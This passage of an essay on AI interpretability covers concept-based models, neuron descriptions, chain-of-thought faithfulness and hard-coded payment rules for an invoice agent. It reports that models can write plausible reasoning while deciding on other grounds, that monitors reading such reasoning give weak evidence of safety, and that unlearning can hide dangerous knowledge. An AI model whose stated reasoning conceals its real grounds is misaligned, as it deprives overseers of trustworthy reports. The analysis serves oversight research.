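Madsen and colleagues emphasise that the base model scores within about 10% of its peers, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. But the instruction-trained version, which is the one that matters for an agent, scored 26% below the average of the other five. The base model also solved only 8.5% and 11.0% of the problems in two programming tests, a serious weakness in an agent that has to write commands.

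Not all of this is due to interpretability. The training text contained little mathematics and code, and for much of the first stage the researchers blanked out too many tokens, which hurt some scores. For a fairer comparison, they trained smaller models of the same designs with and without the concept step. The step caused a small loss in performance that didn't grow with scale. It accounts for 4% of the parameters in the eight-billion-parameter model, and the researchers expect less than 1% in the largest models. These results are encouraging, but they are only indirect evidence of how much the concept step would reduce performance in a model as capable as the best agents.

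Removing the remainder would have forced everything through the concepts, but Madsen and colleagues kept it because performance dropped too much without it.

Users can also steer what the model writes by strengthening or weakening a concept. Steering initially scored 1.02 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines how well the text expresses the concept and how well it reads, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.16. Further training raised steering's score to 1.15, about the same as prompting had scored before that training.

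Steerling-8B represents only one of several designs. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, sort them into five groups:

- Some models add up simple functions that people can plot, like the readable pneumonia model.
- Some tie internal quantities to named concepts, as Steerling-8B does.
- Some keep different kinds of information apart. One model stores several fixed meanings for each word and adds them up in proportions that depend on the context.
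- Some consist of many small modules, with a visible switch that selects which ones handle each input.
- Some have few active connections, so that the paths through them are shorter and easier to trace.

According to the survey, researchers had tested most of these designs only at small or moderate scale and had mostly judged them by proxies such as sparsity, which don't reliably reflect what people understand. Models with few connections also run inefficiently on current hardware.

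### Reading an ordinary network's neurons

Gao and colleagues call a method intrinsic if its readable parts lie on the path of computation, so that changing them changes the output. The neurons of an ordinary network also lie on that path, so people might not need a special design if they could tell what each neuron does.

For years most researchers thought they couldn't interpret a network's individual neurons. One well-known neuron, in a network that classifies images, responded to both the fronts of cars and the faces of cats. The usual explanation was that networks save space by using the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore trained a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that model instead. But the autoencoder is a surrogate that only approximates the original network, so Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes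 applies to it.

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence. Cammarata estimates that in the open language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many odd combinations can be explained by the neuron's history. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, describes the audits as preliminary and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

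Other work supports parts of this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that tracing a computation takes no more neurons than sparse-autoencoder features. In work for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and to seemingly unrelated questions about a Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

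### Does this escape the case against explanations?

Rudin argues, in part, that a surrogate can match a black box while using different inputs. That can't happen when researchers study the quantities the network itself computes with. They can also switch off a neuron and see what changes, without using a second model. A statement such as "switching off this neuron changes the answer in this case" is exactly true of the network, though it leaves out nearly everything else about it.

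People can't read a neuron's raw activations, so they describe each neuron in words, and those descriptions are approximations. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested such descriptions in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off, which made the network's predictions worse, and then filled in activations guessed from the descriptions. For strong activations, this recovered 73% of the loss that such guesses could have repaired.

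These are good results for a sentence or two of English, but even a low error rate can produce mostly false positives. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000, and predictions based on its description are wrong 5% of the time for active and inactive passages alike. Among 1,000 passages, the description would pick out about 50 that don't activate the neuron and about one that does. Each description is therefore a small surrogate with limited fidelity, so Rudin's argument still applies to the descriptions, though no longer to the object of study itself.

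Plausible explanations can also be uninformative. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), several popular methods can produce convincing explanations of networks whose weights are random. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Anyone judging an explanation of a trained network can ask whether the same method explains an untrained one equally well. If it does, its explanations aren't evidence about the trained network.

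Even perfect descriptions of neurons would leave too much to read. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in one model's specialised modules, and the model's error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 models, allowing the same increase in error. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At ten seconds per description, a reader would need 33 days to read about the neurons the largest model needs for one token. These descriptions would also leave out the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text.

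If Cammarata is right, ordinary language models are close to decomposable, at least in their neurons, but nowhere near simulatable. Someone could know what 90% of the neurons do and still understand very little of how they work together to produce a plan. This may explain why experts' judgments differ so much. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

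testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, sets the Goodfire findings against the original aims of this research, which included anticipating harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. That is a demanding standard. A description that fits a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text may fail on the unusual text that leads an agent to do something dangerous.

Finding a particular fault takes less, just as one rule about asthma was enough to discredit the pneumonia network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of retrained models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also examined models trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity, and most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A buyer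 who checked only whether the model failed to answer test questions could miss this.

### Is the written reasoning the policy?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text is the easiest part of an agent to read. The invoice agent might write, "The supplier is on the approved list and the amount matches the order, so I will pay." This looks like a readable policy applied to one case.

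The explanation a language model writes for its action isn't its policy, because the network chooses the action and could do so for some other reason. Madsen and colleagues cite five studies from 2023 to 2025 as evidence that a model can give a sensible chain of reasoning while reaching its answer another way. They attribute this to training, which doesn't require the text to match the computation. Gao and colleagues likewise warn that model-generated explanations may be plausible but unfaithful.

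The reasoning an agent writes before acting can affect the action, because in an ordinary language model every token becomes part of the input for the next one. This probably matters most in long tasks, where the network can't do all the work in one pass and has to store intermediate results in the text. In easy cases, the network may have effectively determined the action before it generates the first word of reasoning.

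Editing a piece of an agent's reasoning helps show how much that piece matters. For example, when an agent is deciding whether to make a payment, an engineer can change "is on the approved list" to "is not on the approved list" in its reasoning and let it continue. If the agent pays anyway, the sentence made no difference in that run, perhaps because the network took the information directly from the list.

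The other experiment changes something that the reasoning doesn't mention. Suppose the agent pays in 80 out of 100 runs when the supplier's email contains the word "urgent", and in 30 out of 100 when it doesn't. The word therefore accounts for at least 50 of the 80 payments, apart from chance variation. If only five of the 80 pieces of reasoning mention urgency, at least 45 leave out something that changed the decision. Those 45 might still contain only true statements, such as that the supplier is on the approved list.

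Written reasoning therefore meets only the broadest definition of interpretability, Doshi-Velez and Kim's, because it presents something in terms people understand. Monitors that read it can still be useful, since a single incriminating sentence may be enough to stop an action. But finding no such sentence is weak evidence that an action is safe, and a person who wants to contest a decision can't assume that the stated reason was the real one.

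### A readable rule at the point of action

Leonelli proposes having a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables connected by explicit probabilities, make the final decision instead of a language model. In the paper's example, a public office decides who is eligible for a benefit. Experts first specify variables such as employment, income and residence. A language model reads the applicant's documents and proposes a value for each variable, and the Bayesian network checks whether the values fit together. If they don't, the network sends a question back to the language model. Otherwise, it calculates the result, which a language model puts into words. The applicant can then challenge a specific variable or probability.

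The proposal is conceptual, and Leonelli says that translating documents into variables is its most uncertain part. A small calculation shows why. Suppose 40% of applicants are unemployed, and the language model reads an applicant's letter as meaning "unemployed". If it reads both kinds of letter correctly 95% of the time, the probability that the applicant is unemployed is

0.4 × 0.95 / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05) ≈ 0.93

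If the language model reads letters correctly only 80% of the time, the probability is about 0.73. Anyone can check the formula, but the result depends on the accuracy of the language model, which is a black box, and only testing can establish that accuracy. Leonelli also warns against letting the model's first reading determine which variables to consult, because a misreading could then exclude the variable that would have revealed the error.

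A simpler version would suit the invoice agent. The language model can read emails and suggest payments, but a short program that it can't change decides whether the money leaves the account. The program might require an approved supplier, a matching account number and a total no higher than the order. It should take these facts from the company's own records and not from the model's summary of the invoice, which may be wrong.

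Reading such a rule closely can expose gaps. If the program compares each invoice with the order separately, a supplier could send ten invoices, each for the full amount, and all ten would pass. The program has to add each new invoice to the total already paid and compare the sum with the order. Once it does, a computer can prove that no sequence of approved payments exceeds an order, whatever the language model writes. The proof assumes that the records are correct and that the agent has no other way to make a payment.

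This works because a payment has an amount, a recipient and an order to check it against. The text of an email to a customer has nothing similar to check it against, so a short rule can limit who receives the email but can't determine whether the text is misleading.
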